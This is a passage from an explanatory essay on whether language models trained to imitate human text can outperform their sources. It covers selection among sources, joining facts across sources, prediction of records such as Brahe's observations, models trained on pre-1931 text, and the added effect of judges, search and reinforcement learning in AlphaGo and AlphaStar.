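Voting can work even when most of the voters know nothing about the question, provided that their guesses are spread evenly across the answers. In Proposition 4, Zhang and colleagues assume that each source is always right in one field and guesses at random in every other. With five such sources, one for each of five fields, and four possible answers to every question, each source scores 100% in its own field and 25% elsewhere, or 40% overall. On any question, the right answer gets 40% of the votes, half from the specialist and half from the guessers, while each wrong answer gets 20%, so a greedy imitator, which always picks the most common answer, scores 100%.

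The margin shrinks as the number of fields grows. With 100 sources and 100 fields, the right answer would get 25.75% of the votes and each wrong answer 24.75%. An ideal imitator with unlimited data would still pick the right answer, but a real model could easily miss such a small difference. People who know nothing about a subject also rarely guess evenly among the answers.

Fortunately, they also tend to write less about it. In the earlier example, a historian and a chemist each wrote 90% of the answers in their own subject, and an exact imitator scored 86% when each of them scored 70%. Abreu and colleagues give a condition for this kind of success in their Theorem 2.1. For two sources $a$ and $b$, let $r_x(f_a)$ be the average reward that $a$ earns on input $x$, and let $g(a \mid x)$ be the share of the data on that input that comes from $a$. An exact imitator can beat both sources only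 if

$$E_x\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0.$$

The product inside the brackets is positive when the better source on an input also wrote more about it. On history questions, the historian leads by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 in accuracy and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in share of the writing, so the product is 0.32. The product is the same for chemistry. If both people had written equally about everything, the product would be zero and, as Proposition 1 requires, the imitator could not beat them both. If each had written 90% of the answers in the *other's* subject, the product would be −0.32 and the imitator would score only 54%.

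The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the historian were also the better chemist and wrote most of the data in both subjects. The expression would be positive, but copying the chemist some of the time could only lower the imitator's score. The proof contains a sharper test. The imitator beats $a$ exactly when

$$E_x\big[g(b \mid x)\,(r_x(f_b) - r_x(f_a))\big] > 0,$$

which means that $b$'s contributions are, on balance, better than what $a$ would have written in their place. It beats $b$ when the same is true with the two reversed, and adding these two inequalities gives the theorem.

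To test selection, Abreu and colleagues divided their invented facts into 5,000 clusters and made each source more accurate on some clusters than on others. Overall, each source knew either 1% or 10% of the facts. A setting, $\alpha$, controlled how closely the sources kept to what they knew. At $\alpha = 1$, a source that was right about 1% of a cluster had a 1% chance of writing down a fact from it. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the chance was about 21%. The model's accuracy improved as $\alpha$ rose and was nearly perfect with enough sources.

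This result is impressive given how little the sources knew, but it doesn't show how much selection achieved by itself. The researchers still drew each source's false beliefs at random, so the errors could also have cancelled out in a vote. A harder test would give all the ignorant sources the same misconception and check whether the specialists' greater output overcame it.

Cunningham describes the same mechanism in language models. They answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist, because those are the people who usually write such answers. They also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer, and when he asked GPT-4 in 2023 for the characteristics of Virgos, it listed them as though they were facts. He expects an imitator to do worse than the average person on subjects where the people who talk the most are the least accurate,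 perhaps including conspiracy theories and partisan politics. He also thinks that fine-tuning on answers by paid writers may have a drawback, because it teaches a model to sound like those writers instead of a specialist.

### Joining facts that no one person holds

Cunningham's third mechanism, which he calls interpolation, can produce an answer that nobody already knew, whereas selection can only find one that somebody did. He illustrates it with two people who have each seen part of a pattern.

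A hypothetical market stall has a base daily profit of 5. The profit rises by 2 on market days and falls by 2 on other days. It also rises by 1 in sunshine and falls by 1 in rain. Anna works only when it is sunny, so she has seen profits of 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 on market days and 5 − 2 + 1 = 4 on other days. Ben works only on market days, so he has seen 8 in sunshine and 5 + 2 − 1 = 6 in rain. Neither has worked on a rainy day without a market, when the profit is 5 − 2 − 1 = 2.

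Anna can work out that the market adds or subtracts 2. But she has never seen rain, so she knows only that the base profit and the effect of sunshine add up to 6. If she follows Cunningham's model and splits that amount evenly, she gives 3 to each and predicts 3 − 2 − 3 = −2. Ben knows the effect of the weather but not of the market, and the same reasoning leads him to predict 3.5 − 3.5 − 1 = −1. Both expect a loss, so a vote between them would be wrong, and so would their average of −1.5.

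A machine that learned from both sets of records could subtract Anna's 4 from 8 to get the market's effect, 4, and Ben's 6 from 8 to get the weather's effect, 2. Subtracting both effects from 8 gives the correct answer, 2, which nobody had written down and neither person could have predicted. On Cunningham's scale this is super-strong performance on that question, and the machine achieved it by fitting human records.

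The example depends on two conditions. First, the effects must add up in the way the machine assumes. If rain mattered more on days without a market, the calculation would give the wrong answer. Second, Anna and Ben must write down what they saw, not what they guess. Cunningham conjectures that if they both wrote confident answers about every kind of day, the machine would learn the average of their beliefs. It would predict −1.5 for the rainy day without a market, and it would be wrong even about the days they had experienced, predicting 2.5 where Anna had seen 4, and 4 where Ben had seen 6.

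Real examples are harder to find. Cunningham wrote in 2023 that he had not thought of a clear question that a language model could answer accurately and no human could. His best candidates involved style and language. GPT-3 could answer questions in Catalan fairly well, although Catalan made up only about 0.02% of its training data. It could therefore probably state some facts in Catalan that no Catalan speaker knew, having learned them from people writing in other languages. A model might also be able to translate between two languages when no living person speaks both, but he knew of no test that confirmed this.

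In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson connected two sets of published medical findings that researchers had failed to put together. Some papers had found that fish oil makes blood less viscous and its platelets less likely to clump. Others had found that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold cuts off the blood supply to the fingers, tend to have more viscous blood and platelets that clump more easily. The two groups of researchers hardly ever cited each other. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help these patients, and he called such unnoticed connections "undiscovered public knowledge". A small clinical trial in 1989 found a benefit for patients whose syndrome had no underlying disease, but not for the others. The link was new to the doctors who treated the condition, though whether such a link counts as original is a separate question.

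### Whether language models join facts silently

Researchers study a simpler version of this problem with two-step questions. Answering "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" requires knowing that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. A model could learn these facts from different people, but it would still have to combine them. Researchers usually test whether the model can name the city immediately, without first writing Hay's name.

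Abreu and colleagues used their invented facts to train Llama 3.2, a language model with a billion parameters. Each source knew a single cluster of facts, and the training data included up to 80,000 two-step statements, each combining two facts from the same source. The test questions needed facts from two different sources. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples and reached 34%. The baseline was 20%, for shortcuts such as giving the answer that most often goes with the last part of the question. Describing the single facts in more varied language raised the model's accuracy to 37%. When the model could write down the linking name, its accuracy rose to over 60%.

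Abreu and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect that a model given enough examples would learn to combine facts. A model that memorises two-step answers has to store one entry for each example. A model that looks up one fact and then another has to store only the single facts, plus a fixed amount of information for joining them. If training favours solutions that need less storage, the model should start joining facts once the examples sufficiently outnumber the facts. But with 80,000 examples and 54,500 facts, the model still got about two-thirds of the questions wrong. Either joining facts takes a lot of storage, or training doesn't simply lead these networks to the smallest solution that fits the examples.

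Larger models did worse in a stricter test. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on invented marriages and birthplaces, with each fact in a separate document. The training data also included 450 sets of facts with answers to two-step questions about where a person's spouse was born, so that the models could learn how to answer such questions. On 243 other sets, the models recalled the single facts but answered the two-step questions no better than chance. The researchers then tried two changes to one model, neither of which helped. They made it store marriages in its earlier layers and birthplaces in its later ones, so that it could look them up in the right order, and separately trained its internal state to represent the spouse's name.

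The models did better when both facts had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, or when one of them came from pre-training. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who had created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it answered about 20% of such questions correctly. The person did not exist, so the model could not have memorised the answer and must have joined the two facts. Balesni and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from results on real or invented facts alone. A model that answers questions about real people may have read the answers somewhere, and one that fails on invented facts may do so partly because it learned them in an artificial way.

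A later experiment gives a likely reason for the failures. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers in a fixed order, so its earlier layers have to work out that Russ's spouse is Hay before its later layers can look up where Hay was born. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the ChessFormer group) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch and found that it switched from the first step to the second at about the fifth layer. When the model learned Hay's birthplace as a single fact, it had already found the answer by that layer, so its later layers learned only to pass the answer on and got no practice at looking it up.

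As a result, the model could join two facts only if the second had already been the final step of another two-step example. In the example above, it would need to have answered a question about the birthplace of someone else's relative, where that relative was Hay. The model learned to answer new combinations when it had this practice, but otherwise its accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued. This may also explain why Abreu's model partly succeeded, since its 80,000 examples would have given it practice with many of the facts in the test.

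The researchers addressed this by running the text through the same layers twice, so that the second pass could look up facts in the layers where the first pass had stored them. This looped design substantially improved the results, but it doesn't always work. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested a looped transformer, a standard one and a third design on data with fewer two-step examples. None of the three ever correctly answered more than 1.2% of the questions whose linking entity had not served as a link during training.

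Zhang and Chen then built models that pass the linking name to the second round in the same form as a word in the input. When they trained their most reliable version to predict only the answers, its accuracy reached nearly 100% and stayed there. When they trained it to predict every token, as developers do with language models, accuracy rose to an average peak of 78% and then fell. It ended between 14% and 86% in different runs, even though the model could still recall both facts. This is a concern for imitation in particular, because the ordinary next-token objective weakened an ability the model had already learned. However, the models were tiny and trained on facts about only 1,000 entities.

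More data and larger networks help, but perhaps slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models with up to 8 billion parameters, pre-trained on a trillion tokens. In one test, seven short sentences gave three people's birth years, said which other people were born in the same years, and asked for the birth year of one of those others. The prompt contained everything the model needed. Random guessing would score 33.3%, and the best transformers managed only about 50%. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

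The most capable commercial models are well past this point. *Think Fast* (2026) tested them without letting them write out any reasoning and found that the best could reliably track data over five or six steps. But these models are much larger, and their developers also trained them with reinforcement learning. This shows that transformers can chain several steps without writing them out, but not that these models learned to do so by imitation. Following a chain of lookups also doesn't necessarily require a model to combine facts it learned from separate documents.

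Writing out the steps removes much of the difficulty. The models that Balesni and colleagues tested answered questions about the same invented facts well when they could name the spouse before the city. Once the model has written Hay's name, it reads the name like any other word in the text, and some source could have answered the question that remains. Abreu and colleagues point out that the model then only has to select the right source, which is easier than joining facts. Current chatbots routinely write out intermediate steps, so their failures to join facts without doing so matter little when the question makes clear which facts to connect.

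Swanson had to notice for himself that it was worth asking whether fish oil would help people with Raynaud's syndrome. A medical literature covering 10,000 substances and diseases contains about 50 million possible pairs, and most of the connections a model could write out between them would lead nowhere. The papers on fish oil gave little sign that Raynaud's was the disease to try, because the people who wrote them didn't know it. An imitator could easily have explained the connection if someone had named the pair, but finding the pair would have taken a search through many others, and only a trial on patients could show that the idea was right.

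## Predicting facts that the writers did not understand

Swanson worked from conclusions that other scientists had already reached. Writing also contains plain records of events, such as weather diaries, election results and laboratory measurements. The people who kept these records often couldn't have predicted the next entry, but a language model is trained to predict it. The model might therefore learn from these records a pattern in the world that none of the writers had noticed.

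### Brahe's journal

In the late sixteenth century, the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe spent decades measuring the positions of the planets. Johannes Kepler later used the measurements to show that Mars moves in an ellipse, and Isaac Newton explained such orbits with his theory of gravity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this history in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI trained on text written up to 1601, which has to predict each position of Mars that Brahe will write in his journal. Brahe never found the laws of planetary motion. But better predictions of Mars lower the AI's loss, so training would strengthen anything inside it that helped it predict when the planet would appear to reverse direction across the sky. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that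 training an AI to predict people is enough, in principle, for it to surpass them.

This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' proof that an exact imitator performs only at the average level of its sources, because Brahe and the AI have different information. Brahe wrote down the position of Mars after looking at it. The AI has only the earlier pages, so it can match his next entry only by forecasting what he was about to see. An AI that did this perfectly would be much better than Brahe at forecasting the sky, though no better at recording it.

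A rough calculation shows how much a model could gain by discovering that Mars's orbit is an ellipse. Before Kepler tried an ellipse, he had a theory of Mars that was sometimes wrong by eight arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), and he rejected it because Brahe's measurements were more accurate than that. Suppose the journal gives positions to the nearest arcminute. A model using the rejected theory might spread its probability evenly over 16 values, giving a loss of ln 16 = 2.77 per entry. A model using the ellipse might narrow the choice to 4 values, giving a loss of ln 4 = 1.39. The reduction of 1.39 per entry is twice what a model would gain by correctly predicting a coin toss. But if the journal supplied 1,000 entries in a training set of a billion tokens, the average loss per token would fall by only 0.0000014. A great many facts about spelling, grammar and common phrases would lower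 it by more, and training might end before the model found the ellipse.

Longer training would not necessarily help. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine training until the predictions are very good, but an AI that reads the same 1,000 entries repeatedly can memorise them. Learning the law has an advantage over memorising only on new entries, or in a model too small to store the old ones.

A pattern can predict the entries in a record without being the law that explains them. Babylonian astronomers predicted the position of Mars by looking up where it had been 79 years earlier, because its movements almost repeat after that time. They could do this without knowing that planets move in ellipses or having a theory of gravity.

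### Harder to predict than to write

Yudkowsky (2023) had already made the argument in a more general form in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (GPTs are the language models behind ChatGPT). One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves. Whoever writes the list can choose 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. A model that predicts the line from left to right is given 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the primes. If the model gave equal probability to all 24 primes that could be the smaller factor, its penalty would be ln 24 = 3.18. If it could factor the number, its penalty would be zero.

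With primes hundreds of digits long, the list is still easy to write, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the products on an ordinary computer. Yudkowsky does not expect GPTs to manage it either. The example shows that a model can keep lowering its loss by becoming better than people at something, but that training may never produce that ability.

Yudkowsky's other examples are closer to ordinary text. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, which the scientists may not have expected. An author may spend days on a passage that a model has to predict as it goes along. Even mistakes can take skill to predict. If a pupil writes that 47 + 38 = 75, the easiest way to predict this is to know that the answer is 85 and that this pupil forgets to carry. He compares the model to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being as error-prone herself.

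The title of Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* is a little confusing, because imitation learning in the usual sense includes the training he describes. He means that a system can predict what people write without thinking like them. Readers who commented on the essay mostly accepted that next-token prediction has no ceiling at human ability. Several objected to his further claim that the task is harder than "being an actual human". They pointed out that being human has no such ceiling either, since a more intelligent person can do more with a life. The comparison makes sense only if it specifies how well somebody has to perform each task. Yudkowsky then endorsed a weaker reading, that training on this task does not guarantee that ability will stop at the human level. Another reader objected that describing the training task does not establish what sort of system the training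 produces.

People are poor at next-token prediction. In "Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction" (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues compared how often people and models guessed the next token correctly on their first try, and how much probability they gave to the correct token. People did worse on both measures than even GPT-3 Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model OpenAI then sold. Yet the same people could have answered questions and written essays far better than Ada. A model can evidently become superhuman at its training task by learning how often words occur together, without understanding much about the events they describe.

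### A wiser person than any in the data

Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist of OpenAI, made a different claim in a 2023 interview with Patel. He suggested asking a sufficiently capable model what a person of great insight, wisdom and ability would do. No such person may exist, but he thought the model could extrapolate from real people. When Patel asked where the model would get that insight, Sutskever answered that it would come from the data of ordinary people, because predicting them well requires understanding the thoughts, feelings and ideas behind their actions. He added that this would work to a considerable degree, though not indefinitely.

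His answer is convincing for some kinds of improvement. Suppose the data includes people who get 60%, 80% and 95% of their multiplications right, and their writing shows how careful they are. From this data alone, a model could learn the rules of multiplication and the effects of carelessness, and then write as an imaginary person who makes no careless mistakes.

Patel's objection is stronger when the wise person would need to know something that nobody knows. A model trained on text from 1600 could learn that better astronomers make more careful measurements, but imitating an even more careful astronomer would not reveal that planets move in ellipses. Its training text would also include many descriptions of geniuses by writers who were not geniuses. Arthur Conan Doyle could make Sherlock Holmes solve difficult crimes because Doyle had decided on the solutions in advance. A model asked to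 write as a genius might learn to give the same impression of brilliance without having the solution.

In the Brahe example, the next entry in the journal shows how wrong the model's prediction was. But the training data contains nothing written by Sutskever's imaginary person, so the loss cannot correct the model's guesses about what that person would say.

### Asking for a record instead of an opinion

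A model might learn a better pattern than its sources knew because it uses different assumptions to extrapolate from the data. Cunningham calls this mechanism "priors". In his example, the world follows a regular cycle. A person estimates each new value from the nearest one already observed and misses the cycle, but a computer with different assumptions finds it in the same observations. There is some precedent, since researchers had found by the 1950s that simple statistical formulas could beat experts at clinical judgements based on a few facts about a patient. Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had outperformed people in this way. Even if a model did learn a better pattern, a user might not be able to get it by asking.

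He compares two prompts. The first is a question about where Venus will be on 16 June. The second is the start of a report, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", which the model has to finish. If the model has found a better pattern than astronomers know, it should still answer the question as an astronomer would, because people's answers to such questions come from their theories. But it should use the better pattern to complete the report, because such reports depend on where Venus actually was. A user who asked whether the observations contained an undiscovered pattern would get the answer that none is known.

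Cunningham suggests that scientists could use a model's predicted observations to identify the pattern themselves. For example, they might ask the model for the position of Venus on 10,000 future dates and look for a formula that fits. People would still have to suspect that there was a pattern to find.

The method also works only for things that people record. Observation logs give a planet's position, but the reason for its motion appears only in people's explanations. An imitator asked for the reason can only continue human opinion, even if its forecasts depend on something better. Training a model to answer questions helpfully may make this worse by encouraging it to treat every prompt as a request for an accepted answer.

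### What a model learned from orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested a version of the Brahe argument on simulated planets. They generated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and turned the planets' positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens to predict the next token.

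The model forecast planets' orbits in new solar systems far better than a baseline that assumed each planet would stay where it was. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the baseline's one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

The researchers next tested whether the model had found Newton's law, which gives the force between a planet and its sun as

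$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. If the model had been computing something like this in order to forecast orbits, a little further training should have been enough to make it output forces. The researchers gave it the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and its answers for the other points were poor. They then trained it on forces from thousands more systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. Five samples produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which distance plays no part at all. When the researchers applied the same procedure to a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law every time.

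A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit around a much heavier sun, so no model could have worked out the mass from the positions. To allow for this, the researchers supplied two true force values from each test system. They also trained another model on pairs of similarly heavy bodies, whose masses can be worked out from their movements, and the resulting formula was again wrong.

However, Newton's law would not have improved the first model's forecasts or lowered its loss. The researchers left out the small pull of the planets on one another, so each simulated planet moved in a perfect ellipse, and Kepler's laws were enough to predict every position. Real planets do disturb each other's orbits, so Newton's law would help more in predicting a sufficiently accurate record of the real sky.

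The same paper describes a similar result for the board game Othello. After further training to output the board, a model often got some of the pieces wrong, but the board it produced still allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The model had kept the distinctions that mattered for predicting the next move and lost some others. This partial knowledge still helped with identifying which player had more pieces on the board. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that had not.

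Vafa and colleagues also tested three commercial models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each was given a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at 10 of them, and had to fill in the missing values. The models were not told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. The models had read about Newton's law many times but failed to recognise that it applied here. The test covered only five solar systems, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

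In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit model's failure to its input. The 7,000 bins started as unrelated tokens, so the model had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly compute a force that depends on distance. The researchers gave new models the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small random errors to them during training so the models would learn to cope with their own mistakes.

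When these models were given 100 earlier positions, their internal states still encoded Kepler's ellipses more accurately than Newton's forces. The researchers measured how accurately they could read these quantities from those states, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The dimensions of the ellipse scored about 0.998 and the forces about 0.9. When the models were given only the last two positions, the score for the forces rose to about 0.999 and the score for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

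Newton's mechanics explains why the number of positions matters. Over a short interval $\Delta t$, the next position of a planet is approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - \frac{GM(\Delta t)^2}{|\mathbf{r}_t|^3}\,\mathbf{r}_t,$$

where $M$ is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the bend caused by gravity. A model that sees two positions can't fit an ellipse to them, so it has to learn the bend. With 100 positions, it can fit the ellipse and follow it round. This turned out to be the better way to forecast, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors in any one of them.

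Newton's forces therefore appeared in the model only when the researchers restricted it in a way that made its forecasts worse, and they knew which restriction to choose because they already knew Newton's laws. They had also given every sun the same mass, and with different masses, two positions would not have been enough. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could find the forces inside the network only because they knew what to look for, and that the network did not produce an equation.

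The two experiments support the Brahe argument as a claim about forecasting. Models trained only to predict records of positions became very good at it, and some of them came to represent the ellipses that Brahe never found. The experiments give much less support to the idea that such training leads to a deeper theory. The first experiment also used 10 million solar systems, whereas Brahe could observe only one.

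### Models trained on old text

A more realistic test would be to train a language model on text from before a certain date and see whether it could make later discoveries. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

The loss alone gives little reason to expect a model trained on text from before 1911 to discover general relativity. By 1911 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. A model could lower its loss on tables of Mercury's position by learning the extra 43 arcseconds as a correction, without any idea of curved space. General relativity explains the number, but it would hardly improve the model's predictions of text written before 1911. Its greatest advantage was in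 predicting effects that nobody had yet recorded, such as how much the sun bends starlight. A 1911 cutoff would leave Einstein's papers on special relativity in the data, which would give the model a large head start if it could read German.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) mention Hassabis's question but report a much easier test. Their model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They showed models of this kind some functions in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write others, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved a few, but all the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing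 a plus sign to a minus. It had learned something about a subject that did not exist when its training texts were written, but it relied heavily on the examples in the prompt.

Models trained only on old text are still so weak that their failure to discover relativity would be little evidence about what imitation can achieve. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913. It scored 27.9% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that usually have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Talkie scored 35.6%. These models score lower than modern ones partly because some questions are about things unknown at the time, and partly because their training text was badly scanned. Levine and colleagues found that training on text from standard scanning software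 was only 30% as efficient as training on text that people had transcribed.

A success would also be hard to interpret, because later text can leak into the training data. Luo and colleagues use the term "lookahead bias" for the resulting error, in which a model appears to predict something that was in its training data. Old books acquire modern introductions, footnotes and library stamps, and catalogues misdate some documents. One model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 produced the words "Digitized by Google". An earlier version of talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and the current version has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

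Filtering reduces the problem but has to be almost perfect. Suppose a collection contains 50 million pages, and one in 1,000 was actually written after the cutoff. A filter that caught 99% of these would still leave 500, and a single encyclopaedia entry on relativity among them might be enough for the model to recall the theory instead of discovering it.

Modern knowledge can also leak in after the first stage of training. Levine and colleagues used recent Claude models to rate talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it, which they say inevitably gave it some modern habits. Luo and colleagues restricted their model's practice answers to words from passages in old books, plus a short list of common function words, although a modern model wrote some of the questions. In a test on relativity, the prompt could also give knowledge away. Asking a model whether gravity and acceleration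 might be the same thing gives it one of Einstein's main ideas.

Researchers often check for leakage by measuring how badly a model predicts descriptions of events, using the same kind of penalty as in training. Luo and colleagues found that historical models had higher penalties for events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's penalty changed much less. But this check can mislead. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, reports that the penalty for later years also rose in a model whose training data included one of the histories used in the test. Later writing may be harder for such models to predict because its language and subjects are less familiar. An average over many events could also fail to reveal a single leaked page about relativity, even if that was the leak that mattered.

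Some developers are trying to test scientific discovery more directly. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a version of GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, that was trained further on physics texts from before 1900. Its developer started from a filtered base model because the standard one contained some later data. The planned last stage is "discovery RL", or reinforcement learning aimed at making discoveries. If the finished model proposed something like relativity, that would therefore be evidence about imitation combined with a judge that scores the model's output.

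## Adding a judge: search and reinforcement learning

The developer of GPT-1900 plans to add a judge, which scores outputs, because imitation alone provides no way to separate a model's rare good outputs from its many poor ones. Developers can use the scores in two ways. In search, software generates many candidates and keeps the best, without changing the model. In reinforcement learning, developers use the scores to update the model.

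### Checking is often easier than producing

Finding the two primes that multiply to 8,633 takes some trial and error, but anyone can check the answer 89 × 97 with one multiplication. Where checking is this much easier, a model that usually fails can still be useful. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

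$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of being correct, pass@1 is 1% and pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct, is $1 - 0.99^{256}$, or 92%. A judge that never made a mistake could pick out a correct attempt whenever there was one, so the model and judge together would succeed 92% of the time.

The judge has to be very good, though. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also 1 in 100 of the wrong ones. Of 256 attempts, about 2.6 would be correct, and the judge would accept them along with about 2.5 wrong ones. A user who picked an accepted answer at random would be right only about half the time.

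People can often judge work that they could not produce. Cunningham explains this by tacit knowledge, which people use to judge things but cannot put into words. Suppose that how much someone likes a slogan depends on whether it is short, whether it rhymes and whether it names the product. Each feature counts as +1 if present and −1 if absent. The person's real weights for these features are 3, −2 and 1, so they dislike rhymes, but they believe that they like rhymes and that their weights are 3, 2 and 1. If they wrote a slogan to suit their stated taste, it would be short, rhyme and name the product, and their real reaction to it would be 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. A computer that had learned to predict their ratings could try all eight combinations and find that the same slogan without the rhyme scores 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and the person would prefer that version when they saw it.

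Cunningham's main evidence is an experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, who trained a model on people's ratings of summaries. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. He warns that the comparison may be unfair, because the raters had explicit criteria and the people who wrote the summaries apparently had no incentive to meet them. Stiennon and colleagues also found that training the model too heavily for high predicted ratings eventually produced summaries that people liked less. The program that predicted the ratings only approximated human taste, and the training had begun to favor summaries that the program overrated.

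### Go and StarCraft

The result of a board game is a judge that takes almost no computation and makes no errors, so games give the clearest evidence of what a judge adds. David Silver, Aja Huang and colleagues at DeepMind built AlphaGo in stages and reported how strong each stage was in "Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search" (2016). They first trained a network only to imitate people, using about 30 million positions from an online Go server, and it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and reinforcement learning made the moves from games it won more likely. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that played like a good amateur.

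Search made the system much stronger. To decide which move to explore next from a position $s$, AlphaGo looked for the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)},$$

where $P$ is the probability the imitator gave to the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has already tried it, $c$ sets how widely to explore, and $Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions it led to. The evaluations came partly from a second network, trained to predict who would win games of self-play. At the start, the search mostly follows human habits. As $N$ grows, the term containing $P$ shrinks and the evaluations take over. The complete system beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016.

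The imitator worked better inside this search than the copy trained by reinforcement learning, even though that copy had beaten it. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because people consider a variety of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. A similar trade-off between variety and choosing the single best option underlies much of the later dispute over language models.

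AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee was a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly ever have played in that position. Some commentators took it for a mistake. Silver said afterwards that the program had estimated the chance of a person playing there at about 1 in 10,000. Low-temperature sampling would never have chosen such a move, and an exact imitator would have played it once in 10,000 tries, with no indication that it was good. AlphaGo chose it because its search kept rating the resulting positions highly, and it won the game. People can find such moves too. AlphaGo had given similar odds to Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which turned that game in his favour.

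The next version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games at all. In "Mastering the Game of Go Without Human Knowledge" (2017), DeepMind's researchers describe how it began with random moves and the rules. For each position in its games against itself, it ran a search, and the researchers trained the network to predict both the search's choice of move and the eventual winner. This was partly imitation, but of a source that was better than the network, because the search had already corrected some of the network's errors. The paper gives these ratings, on a scale where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four:

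| System | Learned from human games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui, the European champion | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network without search | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | No | 5,185 |

The researchers also trained a network of the same design to imitate human games. It remained better than the self-play network at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play network became the stronger player after less than 24 hours of training. A network that played more like humans would have had a lower imitation loss but won fewer games.

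Human data remained important in StarCraft II, a war game in which players command whole armies and see only part of the map. Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind describe their program AlphaStar in "Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" (2019). It first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% of the online rankings. At this stage it outranked 84% of players, which placed it in the lower part of the group it had imitated. Reinforcement learning against a league of other versions of itself then raised it above 99.8% of players. The researchers penalised it throughout for straying too far from human play, and versions that used no human data did much worse.

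### Whether reinforcement learning creates ability

For mathematics and programming, developers now train language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer or runs the code. This makes the models considerably more accurate. Researchers disagree about whether it gives the model new abilities or only makes it more likely to give answers it could already produce.

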